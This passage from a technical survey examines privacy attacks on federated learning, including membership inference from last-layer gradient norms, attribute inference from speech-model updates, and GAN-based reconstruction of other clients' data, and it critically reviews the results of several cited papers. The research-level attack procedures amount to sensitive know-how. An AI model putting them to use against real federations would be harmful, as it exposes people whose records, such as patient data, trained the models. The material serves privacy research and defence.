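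When Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez rewrote the attack, it still worked, but less well than Gu and colleagues had reported. The bug may not explain the whole difference, because the new version measures confidence by the probability of the correct class, whereas Bai and colleagues describe the original measure as a modified prediction entropy, which also uses the probabilities of the other classes.

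### The size of the last layer's gradient

Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez proposed a different number for each round, the norm (length) of the gradient for the last layer's parameters:

$$R(M,x) = \left\lVert \nabla_{W^*} L(M(x), y) \right\rVert$$

Here $W^*$ stands for those parameters, *y* for the correct answer and *L* for the loss. The attack classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each round's number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. With ten rounds it has only eleven parameters to learn.

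For a standard classifier, a short calculation shows what the norm measures. Let *h* be the list of features that enter the last layer, *p* the list of predicted probabilities, and $e_y$ a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. With the usual loss, $-\log p_y$, and leaving out the layer's constant terms, the gradient is the product $(p - e_y)h^{T}$, so

$$R(M,x) = \lVert p - e_y \rVert \cdot \lVert h \rVert$$

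The first factor is 0.03 if the model gives 98% to the correct class and 2% to one other, and 0.57 if it gives them 60% and 40%. The norm therefore mostly measures how wrong the prediction is, scaled by the size of the features, and should perform much like the confidence series. Its advantage is that it can also be computed for models that predict a quantity, such as a patient's length of stay, and have no class probabilities. Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez did not test the attack on such a model.

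They compared the two attacks in federations of three clients with 10,000 records each. One federation trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 for ten rounds, and the other trained on the shopping records for twenty. Every client went through its data five times per round, for a total of 50 passes over the images or 100 over the shopping records, and this much repetition favours the attacker.

The attacker was either a passive server, a malicious server that averaged the target client's model only with the shadow model, or a passive participant. The table gives averages over ten runs. The false positive rates follow from the reported precision and recall if half of the tested records were members, an assumption consistent with the reported accuracies.

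| | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | AUC | AUC of the rewritten CS-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, passive server | 89% | 95% | 17% | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Images, malicious server | 93% | 97% | 12% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Images, participant | 73% | 80% | 34% | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Shopping, passive server | 71% | 94% | 53% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Shopping, malicious server | 72% | 93% | 48% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
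| Shopping, participant | 67% | 92% | 59% | 0.73 | 0.72 |

As the calculation suggests, neither attack is clearly better. The gradient attack did slightly better for a passive server on images, and the confidence-series attack did better for a participant on images and for both servers on shopping records.

The false positive rates are very high. On the shopping records, the attack flagged about half of all non-members, so its true positive rate of over 90% means little. Even the passive server on images, with an accuracy of 89%, would be right about only 5% or so of the candidates it flagged if one candidate in a hundred were a member. Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez do not report true positive rates at low false positive rates, so their results do not show whether either attack can identify even a few members with confidence. They also do not report how accurate the shared models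 were, which makes it hard to judge how much the models overfitted.

The shadow data may have been better than a real server could get. The paper assumes that the server has no records of its own and generates synthetic ones, but it doesn't describe a generator for these experiments. The shadow records apparently came from the same public datasets as the clients' records.

The attack added less than a minute to training in each case. On images, the federation took 185 seconds to train without an attack, 244 seconds with a server attacking it and 195 seconds with a participant attacking it. The server's extra time went mainly into training the shadow model, which is a fourth local model in a federation of three and so should add about a third to the training time. The measured increase was 32%. A participant already has its shadow model, so its attack added only 5%. On the shopping records,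 where training took 46 seconds, the increases were 62% for the server and 31% for the participant.

Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez present efficiency as a main benefit of their method. They did not time the attack by Nasr and colleagues, which computes the gradients of every layer, but their method should be far faster. It took as long as the confidence series on images and slightly longer on shopping records.

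### Why averaging weakens a participant's attack

On images, the passive server's accuracy was 16 points higher than the participant's. The server sees the target client's model by itself, while the participant sees only an average, in which each of *N* equally large clients has a share of 1/*N*. Let $\Delta_k$ be the change that client *k* makes to the parameters in one round. For small changes, the effect of the round on a record's loss is roughly

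$$L(x; w_{t+1}) - L(x; w_t) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla L(x; w_t)\cdot \Delta_k$$

Suppose one of ten clients holds the record. Its update alone would lower the record's loss by 0.50, while each of the other updates would lower it by 0.20, because those clients learn general features that also help with this record. A server that compares the updates finds a difference of 0.30. A participant sees only the average, which lowers the loss by (0.50 + 9 × 0.20)/10 = 0.23, compared with 0.20 if no client held the record, so it has to detect a difference of 0.03. Subtracting its own update helps only slightly, because the target's share of the average then rises from a tenth to a ninth.

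Clients with more records have more weight in the average, so averaging hides a small hospital's records from the other participants better than a large hospital's, although the small hospital's model may overfit more.

The 1/*N* rule describes a single round, but the client trains on the same records in every round and pushes the global model in a similar direction each time, so the traces can accumulate. This may be why attacks by participants still work well in small federations. With four participants, Nasr and colleagues measured attack accuracies of 72.2% for a participant and 79.2% for the server on DenseNet, and 65.8% and 72.4% on the shopping records.

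Their image tests also understate the dilution. There were too few images to give each participant a separate set of 30,000, so the sets overlapped. An image held by three participants has three shares in the average, while a record in a federation of hospitals with mostly different patients would usually have one.

In the test by Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez, the participant was also at a disadvantage because it trained its attack classifier on series from its own local model but had to apply it to series from the averaged global model. Averaging with other clients' models makes the traces of members fainter. The averaged model probably also predicts new records better than a local model does, which would make non-members look more like members. On images, the participant did miss members and mistake non-members for members more often than the server.

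*FedMIA* (2024) proposes that the server also use the other clients' updates as a reference when it tests one client's model. Participants can sometimes attack a single client's model too, rather than an average. Bai and colleagues describe sequential federations, in which each client passes its local model directly to the next.

Active attackers can offset some of the dilution. A malicious server can do this by isolating a client. In tests by Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez, isolation raised attack accuracy by four points on images but only one on shopping records. Malicious clients can do it by sending manipulated updates, as in *Find a Scapegoat* (2025), which also proposes a partial defence.

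### Inferring attributes instead of membership

The attacker can label its shadow data with any property it knows, not only membership. In *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, Feng, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) used shadow training to infer a speaker's gender from the updates a client sent while training a model to recognise emotions in speech. Each client held recordings of one speaker, as a phone might.

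They had three public collections of acted speech, with 10, 91 and 12 speakers. In each experiment, one collection supplied the target federation's clients and the other two supplied the shadow data, so the attacker never trained on the target's speakers. The attacker simulated five federations with the same model and settings as the target, and recorded every update with the gender of the client that sent it. Under federated averaging, a client returns new parameters, so the attacker converted them into an average gradient:

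$$g' = \frac{\theta^{t} - \theta^{t}_k}{T\eta}$$

Here $\theta^t$ is the global model, $\theta^t_k$ is client *k*'s local model, *T* is the number of local training steps, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The attack classifier learned to predict gender from these gradients. To test it, Feng and colleagues drew one update at random from a client's whole training history, repeated this ten times per client, and counted the correct predictions.

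Between 70% and 94% of the predictions were correct, depending on the dataset and the software used to extract features from the recordings. In a variant of federated training where clients send the gradient from a single batch of data, the range was 73% to 97%. Random guessing would be right about half the time. The attack worked even though Feng and colleagues had standardised each speaker's features, which removes simple differences such as a higher average pitch.

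Nearly all of the information came from the first layer. Under federated averaging, the attack scored between 70% and 94% using that layer's updates alone, 52% to 61% using the second layer's, and close to chance using the last layer's. Nasr and colleagues found the reverse for membership. The first layer may reveal more about attributes because it works directly on the features of the voice, while later layers keep mainly what the model needs to recognise emotions. A defence that protects only the last layer might therefore reduce membership leakage but leave attributes exposed.

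These results come from a small number of people. To obtain more clients, Feng and colleagues split each speaker's recordings in the two smaller collections among ten clients, so the 100 and 120 clients represent only 10 and 12 people. The collection with 91 speakers is better evidence, and the success rate under federated averaging was lower there, between 70% and 84%. Gender was also the same for every recording on a client, so the whole update reflected it. A hospital's update mixes male and female patients, so this attack would not reveal any individual patient's sex.

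Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez tried to infer an attribute of a single record. Their attacker knows that a patient's record was in the training set and knows every value in it except one. The attacker fills in each possible value and computes the resulting series of last-layer gradient norms, expecting the correct value to produce smaller norms. A shadow model trained on complete records is used to train the attack classifier to distinguish the correct value's series from the others. On breast tumour measurements, where the missing value was whether the cell area was large or small, a passive server inferred the value correctly 90% of the time.

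That figure is weak evidence of leakage from the model. The record's other measurements included the radius and perimeter, from which anyone could estimate the area without attacking a model. The reported precision and recall also imply that most of the tested records had the same answer, so always giving that answer would have been right for about 75% of them. Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez do not compare their attack with either of these simple methods.

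Shadow models can also reveal the make-up of a client's data. In *FL-TIA* (2023), Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues studied organisations that jointly train a model to detect network intrusions. They trained shadow models on data with known proportions of hostile and normal traffic, then compared their predictions with those of a client's local model. The closest match indicated the proportion of hostile traffic in the client's recent data, and a sudden rise between rounds suggested that the client was under attack. With 1,000 records per target model, the mean squared error was 0.006, which corresponds to a typical error of about 8 percentage points. With 10,000 records, it was 0.029, or about 17 points.

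### Why an attack classifier ages

An intrusion detector has to keep learning as new traffic arrives. Sandeepa and colleagues also wanted to learn when a given record entered the training data, which could reveal when an incident took place. The attacker estimates the record's membership probability in successive rounds. If the estimate is below a threshold in round 20 and above it in round 25, the record probably entered in between. Comparing rounds this way requires an attack classifier that works equally well in both.

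A classifier trained in one round learns to distinguish members from non-members by the model's outputs in that round, but those outputs keep changing. Suppose that in round 20 the model's average confidence is 0.80 on members and 0.60 on non-members, and the classifier learns to separate them at 0.70. If the averages rise to 0.95 and 0.75 by round 30, the gap is the same, but the 0.70 threshold now misclassifies most non-members as members. Data added during training cause another problem, because a record added two rounds ago has had less effect on the model than one present from the start.

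Sandeepa and colleagues observed this decline over ten further rounds in federations of 50 clients, on two network-traffic datasets. They plot the fall in accuracy but do not give figures. To counter it, they retrained the classifier in every round. The attacker controls some of the clients and feeds its own records into the federation through them, so it knows that these records are members. It adds the current global model's predictions on them to the predictions of five shadow models, which it trains only once. With these updates, the classifier kept roughly its initial accuracy.

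The combination also worked better than either source of training examples alone. In round 21, on the older of the two datasets, the classifier's accuracy was 79.7% with both sources, 66.7% with only the shadow models' predictions and 69.9% with only the federated model's. The reported precision and recall imply that a little over a third of the test records were members, so answering "non-member" every time would have been right for about 62% to 66% of them. The shadow models alone added very little over that baseline. The attacker had also fed in the test records itself, as it had those used for retraining. Results might differ for records that belong to another organisation, which are the ones a real attacker would care about.

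Round-by-round shadow training largely avoids ageing. Each shadow model starts from the same global model as the target client does in that round, so the attacker always compares models of the same age. The resulting classifier fits only the rounds it was trained on, so an attacker who wants to use an eleventh round has to train the shadow model once more and refit the classifier. Refitting a logistic regression takes almost no time, but the attacker needs suitable records to train the shadow model for as long as the federation runs.

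## Using the shared model to generate missing data

A participant has its own records, but they may not help much in attacking another client. An attack like Shokri and colleagues' needs examples of members and non-members from every class it tests. A participant that holds only the digits 0 to 4 can train a shadow model on them, but that model gives no examples of how a network behaves on a 7 it was trained on. Two hospitals that treat the same disease may use different scanners or see different patients, so a confidence score that suggests membership at one may be ordinary for non-members at the other.

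The random search that Shokri and colleagues used to make missing records was slow and might fail on high-resolution images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) can replace this search by training a generator to produce suitable records directly. In a federation, the attacker receives the global model in every round and can train the generator against it.

### How a GAN learns

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks against each other. The generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *z* into a record *G(z)*. The discriminator *D* takes a record and estimates the probability that it is real. The two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

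$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator labels real records as real, and the second is high when it labels generated ones as fake. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise the sum and adjusting the generator to lower the second term, the only one the generator affects.

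For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_{data}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_{data}$ and $p_g$ are the distributions of real and generated records. If some kind of image is three times as common among real records as among generated ones, this discriminator gives it a score of 0.75, and the generator can lower its loss by producing more such images. If the generator produces too many of them, the score falls below 0.5. The two distributions match when the score is 0.5 everywhere.

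This result assumes that training can adjust the distributions themselves. In practice, training adjusts the parameters of two neural networks, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, points out that the proof of convergence no longer applies. Goodfellow and colleagues also warn that a generator trained for too long against an unchanged discriminator may turn many random inputs into the same output.

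They also recommend changing the generator's loss. Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated records with high confidence. $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ is then almost flat, so the generator learns slowly. It learns faster if it maximises $\log D(G(z))$ instead. When *D* is 0.01, the second expression changes 99 times as fast as the first.

A discriminator normally learns from real records, which are exactly what the attacker lacks.

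### The shared model as discriminator

Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, found a way round this. A participant already holds a network that has learned from the other participants' real records, namely the shared model. Their attack works as follows:

1. The victim declares that it holds classes *a* and *b*. The attacker declares *b* and an invented class *c*.
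2. The participants train the shared model until its accuracy passes a threshold.
3. The attacker copies the current model to use as a discriminator, and trains a generator to produce images that the copy assigns to class *a*.
4. The attacker labels the generated images as class *c*, trains its local model on them and uploads the result.
5. The victim trains on its real records again. The model now has to separate the real *a* from the forgeries in *c*, so it learns more detail about *a*, and the attacker's next copy contains that detail.

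*Key Protected Classification for Collaborative Learning* (Sariyildiz, Cinbis and Ayday, 2019) explains that the shared classifier has no output for "real" or "generated". The invented class compensates for this. The generator maximises the probability of the chosen class.

Hitaj and colleagues tested this attack on images and judged the results by eye. In one test on handwritten digits, the victim held 0 to 4 and the attacker held 5 to 9. The generator produced recognisable digits from the victim's classes, and they were visibly sharper with the invented class than without it. The generator began producing good results once the shared model reached about 80% accuracy. In another test, 40 honest participants each held photographs of one person's face and the attacker had no data, yet its generator produced a recognisable likeness of a victim's face.

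Participants in these experiments took turns to update the shared model. Federated averaging weakens the attack because the forgeries have only a small effect on each new model. *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2018) tested the attack with 20 clients and averaged updates, and the generated faces never became recognisable. The attack also reduced the shared model's accuracy and made it fluctuate from round to round, which other participants might notice.

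Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, raised the more basic objection that when all images in a class look alike, a generated image resembles every one of them, whether or not it was in the training set. A generated 9 resembles every handwritten 9, and a face generated for one person's class in a face-recognition model resembles any photograph of that person. When they ran the attack on a model that classifies faces by gender, it produced a generic female face, which did not show whether a particular woman's photograph was in the training set. They found no evidence that the GAN could distinguish a training image from another image of the same class. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same criticism, noting that the only tests used digits and faces.

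They also object that the attack relies on one participant holding all the data for the target class, and they knew of no real deployment where this was so.

### From a class to a client

Wang and colleagues moved the attack to the server, which receives each client's update separately. In every round, the server loads the global model plus the victim's update into a discriminator that outputs whether an image is real, which class it belongs to, and whether it comes from the victim.

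The server can learn to recognise real images from the test set that it uses to monitor the model. It has no images from the victim, so it constructs substitutes. Starting from random noise, it adjusts a set of images *X* until training on them would produce almost the same update as the client sent:

$$X_k = \arg\min_X \; \lVert u_k - u(X) \rVert_2 + \lambda\, TV(X)$$

Here $u_k$ is client *k*'s update, *u(X)* is the update that *X* would produce, and *TV* penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty.

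In a federation of ten clients, Wang and colleagues rotated all the victim's digit images, and the generated digits were rotated too. In a test with faces, the victim held photographs of people wearing glasses, while other clients held photographs without glasses, including some of the same people. The generated faces wore glasses. The attack had therefore learned features of one client's data that could not be inferred from the class alone.

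But rotation and glasses were properties of all the victim's images. The experiments did not test whether generated faces were closer to photographs the victim had used than to unused photographs of the same people wearing glasses. The paper describes the attack as working "without inferring the membership of a given sample".

Its numerical comparison also does not show how closely the generated images match the victim's data. It uses the inception score, which measures how recognisable and varied generated images are. The server's attack scored 1.42, or 1.61 when the server isolated the victim from the other clients, compared with 1.18 for the attack by Hitaj and colleagues. Real photographs scored 1.55, lower than one set of generated images, so the score cannot measure closeness to the victim's data.

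### Generated records for membership inference

According to Bai and colleagues, *GAN Enhanced Membership Inference* (Zhang et al., 2020) was the first paper to use GANs to strengthen membership inference by an insider. The attacker is a participant that lacks data for training an attack classifier because each participant's records are independent of the others'. It uses a GAN to make its attack data more diverse. Zhang and colleagues report an attack accuracy of 98% and conclude that diverse data and overfitting make federated models vulnerable.

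An accuracy of 98% would be far above the 67% to 73% that Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez report for participant attacks, but different data and test conditions may account for much of the gap. Bai and colleagues list random guessing as the only baseline. The same attack might have beaten random guessing without the generated records, so the comparison does not show how much those records contributed.

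Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Model-Level Membership Privacy Leakage*, describe a related attack that aims to tell whether a record belongs to one particular client. The attacker is again a participant. Before training begins, all clients declare which classes they hold, and the attack assumes that no two clients hold the same class. It has five steps:

1. In each round, the attacker copies the new global model into the discriminator.
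2. The generator turns 100 random numbers into an image. If the discriminator assigns the image to the class the attacker wants, the attacker keeps it. Otherwise, the attacker updates the generator and tries again.
3. The global model labels each generated image with a class.
4. When the attacker has images of every class, it trains a new classifier on them.
5. The attacker runs this classifier on a suspect record. If the predicted class is one that the target client declared, the attacker marks the record as a member, and otherwise as a non-member.

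In the first step, the attacker copies the global model and uses it in place of a discriminator trained on real records. A discriminator learns to separate real images from generated ones, whereas the global model has only learned to separate classes from each other, so Chen and colleagues are wrong to call the two equivalent. Their attacker also doesn't send generated images back into the federation as an invented class, so the victim's training never exposes the generator's mistakes.

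The third step can give an unclear image the wrong label, a problem that some later attacks address with active learning.

The generator's loss is printed with the wrong sign. The paper gives it as

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log D(G(z))]$$

and instructs the attacker to minimise it. When the discriminator gives an image a probability of 0.9, the logarithm is about −0.1, and when it gives 0.1, the logarithm is about −2.3. Minimising the loss would therefore teach the generator to make images that the discriminator rejects. The expression needs a minus sign in front, or the attacker has to maximise it, as Goodfellow and colleagues do. The generated digits in the paper grow clearer over the rounds, so the mistake is probably in the text and not in the code.

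### The reported results

Chen and colleagues tested the attack over 400 rounds of training with five participants, one of them the attacker. They used two ten-class datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). The global model reached 99.45% accuracy on MNIST and 93.71% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the attacker began generating images once the model was 93% accurate. The generated digits had blurred but recognisable outlines after 100 rounds and clearer ones after 400. The paper shows no generated CIFAR-10 images, so readers cannot judge how well the generator worked on that dataset.

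The attack worked best when the target client held data from one class and got worse with two, three and five classes. On CIFAR-10 with one class, its accuracy was close to 76%. Chen and colleagues compare this with about 76% for the active attack by Nasr and colleagues on CIFAR-100. The comparison means little, because the attack by Nasr and colleagues had to separate members from non-members, while this one only had to recognise a class.

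An extended version by much the same team, *User-Level Membership Inference for Federated Learning in Wireless Network Environment* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021), reports that the participant's precision and recall both fell from over 80% with one class to about 50% with five. The team attributes the decline to the participant not knowing which client's data each class of generated data imitates.

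The published rule does not predict this decline. Suppose the attacker's classifier recognises 90% of the images in each class and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other nine classes. If the client holds one class and the test contains equally many images of all ten, precision and recall are both 90%. If the client holds five classes, mistaking one of them for another does not matter, because the attacker still marks the image as a member, so precision and recall should both rise to about 94%.

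Part of the decline may be due to clients holding the same classes. The extended paper's chart counts the classes held "by each participant". Five participants with three classes each would need fifteen classes to avoid overlap, but MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten. If some clients shared classes, the attack would have marked other clients' records as the target's, which lowers precision. This would not lower recall, because the target's own records would still be in its declared classes.

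Zhao and colleagues also tested an attack by a malicious server, which isolates the target client and uses that client's model as the discriminator. The number of classes did not affect this attack, which they attribute to the server's ability to target one client. However, they tested the server attack on photographs of 40 people, one class per person, and the participant attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With 40 classes, five clients can each hold five classes without overlap. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the attacker's position from that of the dataset.

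### Recognising a class is not recognising a member

A classifier that recognises the digit 2 should do so whether or not anyone trained on the particular image. Suppose the target client has declared that it holds the digit 2, and the attacker tests 100 images of 2s that the client used and 100 that nobody used. A perfect classifier would identify all 200 as 2s and mark them all as members. Only the first 100 are members, so its accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

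Chen and colleagues did not run this test. Their test set consisted of training records from the target client and from other clients, who by assumption held other classes. Every record in it was a member of the global model's training set, so the test was really about source. The following table compares the two kinds of test for a perfect classifier:

| | 100 of the client's 2s and 100 of another client's 7s | 100 used and 100 unused 2s |
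|---|---|---|
| Client's records marked as members | 100 | 100 |
| Other records marked as members | 0 | 100 |
| Share of the client's records found | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 50% |
| Attacker's advantage | 1 | 0 |

The problem would not show in the score even if the test set contained unused 2s. Chen and colleagues divide the number of records marked as members by the number of the client's records in the test. This would give 200% in the second column if taken literally, so they presumably count only the client's own records among those marked, as their chart of true positives and false negatives suggests. The score is then a true positive rate, which an attacker could raise to 100% by marking every record as a member. They also plot false positive rates, but those false positives are records from other clients.

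The attack doesn't need a GAN either. The attacker already has the global model, which classifies new digits with 99.45% accuracy and new CIFAR-10 images with 93.71%. The attacker could run this model on the suspect record and compare the predicted class with the declaration. If a one-class client's CIFAR-10 class is about as easy to classify as the others, this should find about 94% of the client's records, compared with roughly 76% for the classifier trained on generated images. For digits, the attacker could use a classifier trained on public data or look at the image.

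The attacker therefore learns about the client only from the declared classes. Chen and colleagues argue that declaring a class reveals nothing valuable, since the label "1" does not show how a particular 1 slants. But their proposed defence would hide the declarations from other participants, leaving the attacker with nothing to compare its predictions with.

### When clients share classes

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that clients usually share some classes. They defend their assumption by citing research institutes in different countries that each study a different variant of a virus and are unwilling to exchange data. When clients do share classes, they say, the main difficulty is identifying which generated records resemble the victim's. They propose two solutions but test neither.

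An attacker could sort records by a feature that the model was not trained to predict. For example, if clients around the world train a model to detect whether people wear glasses, the attacker could sort the faces by complexion to find those from the target's region. This might help identify the source of a record already known to be in the training set. It would not reveal whether a record was in the training set, because the attacker would also select photographs of people from that region with the same complexion that were never used for training.

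The other is collusion, either with the server or among several participants. A server could give the attacker the target client's local model, but the attacker would then have better options than a GAN. The attacker could use Hu and colleagues' rule, which compares the loss on a record across the clients' models, or train shadow models to imitate the local model.

Zhao and colleagues concede that their method is still at a "primary stage" and that the attacker's task is relatively easy when clients hold separate classes. They say they have not reached the "advanced stage", which is attributing records of a shared class to the right client.

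### Why generators produce typical examples

With the sign corrected, a generator aiming at class *m* minimises

$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log f_m(G(z))]$$

where $f_m$ is the probability that the global model gives to that class. Any image that the model assigns to class *m* with near certainty brings the loss close to zero, whether it resembles a training record or not.

Suppose the model classifies a 2 from the training set as a 2 with probability 99.9%, a new 2 with probability 99% and random noise with probability 10%. The losses are 0.001, 0.01 and 2.3. Almost all the reduction in loss comes from producing any recognisable 2, and very little from moving closer to a training image. Membership attacks depend on the small difference between the first two losses, but the procedure of Chen and colleagues accepts an image as soon as the model assigns it to the right class.

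The loss also does not reward the generator for producing varied images. In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator lowers its score for any kind of image the generator produces too often. The global model does not learn from the generated images, so the generator could produce the same convincing 2 every time. It could even produce images that a person would not recognise as a 2, because classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong labels. Hitaj and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network classified slightly altered pictures of a school bus, a temple and other things as an ostrich.

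A perfect GAN would not by itself enable an attacker to tell members from non-members. It would draw new records from the same distribution as the real ones. In the membership game, both members and non-members come from that distribution, so a generated record would on average be as similar to non-members as to members. It could reveal a member only if the generator had memorised particular training records.

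Hitaj and colleagues placed each generated digit next to the most similar image in the victim's training set, and the pairs look alike. A test for memorisation would also compare each generated digit with the most similar image in an equally large set of digits not used in training. If the training images were consistently closer, this would be evidence that the generator had reproduced something specific to them.

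Typical examples can still be harmful. If a class consists of one person's photographs, the generated face shows what that person looks like. Hitaj and colleagues also give the example of a device that holds cancer patients' records. A generator would produce records of patients who do not exist, but all of them would have cancer, which could reveal the kind of data the device holds.

They stress that none of this violates differential privacy for individual records, which limits how much any one record can affect the model. That limit makes it hard to infer whether a record was in the training data, but the model can still learn what a class looks like. In their experiments, the generator kept working when participants added noise to their updates, though the noise was weak enough that the paper calls its protective effect questionable. With stronger noise, both the generator and the shared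 model failed.

### Why the method failed on text

Zhao and colleagues wanted to extend the attack from images to text. An image generator improves its output by using the discriminator's gradient to make each pixel slightly lighter or darker, and the result is still an image. Text consists of separate words or characters, which can't change by small amounts, so the gradient does not translate into a usable change. An ordinary discriminator also scores only complete texts, and its score doesn't indicate where a sentence went wrong.

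They tried SeqGAN, which uses reinforcement learning to avoid both problems. It treats the choice of each word or character as an action, completes the unfinished text in several ways, and rewards the choice according to the discriminator's average score for the completed versions. The loss fell on synthetic data, but when applied to real Chinese poetry, the method generated very poor text. They could not decide what class labels to give this text, so they could not use it to train the attack's classifier.

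Today's language models write much better text, which reduces this obstacle. The attacker would still need a class label for each generated poem, and a classifier trained on those labels would recognise kinds of poem rather than the specific poems the target client had used.

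## Turning generated records into training material for the attack

An attacker can train shadow models on the output of a generator that produces typical examples of a class, even though the generator does not reveal which records a client used. Shadow training doesn't require real records.

### A known label and a guessed one

Every generated record needs two labels. One, the membership label, is exact because the attacker decides which records train the shadow model and which to hold back. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) notes that this is true of shadow models in general, since whoever trained the model can assign a membership label to any input.

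Generated records may work better than public ones as non-members. Round-by-round attacks start each shadow model from a copy of the global model, which already carries traces of the clients' records. If the attacker holds back a public photograph as a non-member but some client has already trained on it, the label is wrong. This error is less likely with a newly generated image, which is very unlikely to be in any client's dataset.

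A generated record's class label is a guess, and wrong guesses make members and non-members look easier to separate than they are. Suppose that, with correct labels, a shadow model's average confidence in the labelled class is 0.97 on members and 0.85 on non-members. A model trained on an image of a 4 labelled "9" has to memorise the label, and its confidence in "9" might be 0.90. If the attacker held the image out of training, the confidence might be 0.05. With one label in five wrong, the averages become about 0.96 for members and 0.69 for non-members. An attack classifier with a threshold halfway between the averages would use 0.82 instead of 0.91, and would misclassify most real non-members, whose average is 0.85, as members.

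### Labels from the target model

The easiest source of class labels is the target model's own prediction. *ALGANs* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2022) argues that these labels may be imprecise when the model's output is ambiguous. If the model gives an image a probability of 0.51 for "4" and 0.47 for "9", the image is labeled "4", and the shadow model trains on that label just as it would if the probability were 0.99.

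Confident labels also introduce a bias, because the target model's predictions always match the labels it assigned, but it often misclassifies real records it has not seen. The shopping model that Nasr and colleagues attacked misclassified a fifth of new records and none of its training records, so any record it misclassified was a non-member. A shadow model that starts as a copy of the target model keeps most of this agreement with the labels, so the attack classifier sees few misclassified non-members to learn from.

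*Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) cites earlier work in which a substitute model trained on generated data classified about as well as the target. But a good shadow model needs more than accuracy on new records. Its outputs on its own training records must also resemble the target's outputs on the target's training records.

### Active learning

Xie and colleagues use a GAN to make the attack data more diverse and active learning to label the results. Active learning is useful when only a few records can be labelled reliably. It selects the records that a model classifies with the least confidence, and a more reliable source, usually a person, labels only those. If the target model had low confidence on 300 of 10,000 generated digits, an attacker could label these 300 by hand and use the model's predictions as labels for the rest.

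Labeling generated records by eye works for digits because anyone can read them. For CT scans the attacker would need a radiologist, and for many kinds of tabular data no one could tell the class by looking. Some generated images also have no correct label, such as a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9. The attacker could discard these, but would then be left with only the images that are easy to classify.

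Xie and colleagues report that active learning gives the attack high accuracy. Sui, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-level membership inference attacks in federated Learning based on active GAN*, also combine a GAN with active learning, to decide both whether a record was used in training and which client it came from. They report good results on five datasets. The two papers share several authors, so the second extends the first more than it independently confirms it.

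### Copying probabilities instead of labels

Distillation avoids choosing a class at all, since an image that the target rates 0.51 and 0.47 keeps both numbers. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target's probabilities *p* and the shadow model's probabilities *q*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The divergence is zero when the two lists agree.

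Xu and Tan (2025), in *Optimizing membership inference attacks against low self-influence samples by distilled shadow models*, built an attack on this idea. They had no generated data and no federation. Their attacker holds real auxiliary images and can query a centrally trained classifier. The offline version works as follows:

1. The attacker splits its images into a reference set and a shadow set. It trains a reference model, an imitation of the target, on half of the reference set with ordinary class labels.
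2. It distils several shadow models from the reference model, each on a random part of the shadow set.
3. For every image in the reference set, it records the reference model's loss and the mean and standard deviation of the shadow models' losses. The membership label is whether the image trained the reference model. An attack classifier learns from these examples.
4. The attacker distils a second group of shadow models from the target, computes the same three numbers for the suspect record, and passes them to the classifier.

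The reference set needs class labels, both to train the reference model and to compute the losses, but the shadow set does not. Each set had 20,000 images in the experiments, so distillation removed the need for about half the labels.

Distilled shadow models are poor examples of how a model scores its own training records. Suppose the target never trained on a certain image and gives its class a probability of 0.85. A shadow model distilled on that image learns to output 0.85 as well, so the image gets a non-member's score even though it is in the shadow model's training set. The offline attack therefore uses distilled models only to estimate how hard a record is, and takes its examples of membership from the reference model.

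Xu and Tan tested the two changes separately on CIFAR-10, using the online version, in which some of the shadow models also train on the suspect records. The table gives the AUC and the share of members found at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Shadow models | Normal-curve test, as in LiRA | Trained attack classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on class labels | 19.2%, AUC 0.801 | 19.8%, AUC 0.810 |
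| Distilled from the target | 18.1%, AUC 0.649 | 20.4%, AUC 0.822 |

Distillation sharply lowered the AUC of the normal-curve test. A likely reason is that the "in" models copy the target's score on a record whether or not the target trained on it, so non-members also seem to fit the "in" curve. The attack classifier can correct for this because it learned from distilled models with the same fault. With the classifier, distilled models did about as well as labelled ones. The advantage of 0.6 percentage points is smaller than the spread between runs, about 0.7 points in each case.

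The comparison with offline LiRA is less reliable. Xu and Tan report that offline LiRA detected 0.4% of members on CIFAR-100 at a false positive rate of 1%, worse than random guessing, while their own offline attack detected 40.7%. Carlini and colleagues found that offline LiRA did nearly as well as the online version on CIFAR-10, so the weak baseline probably accounts for much of the gap.

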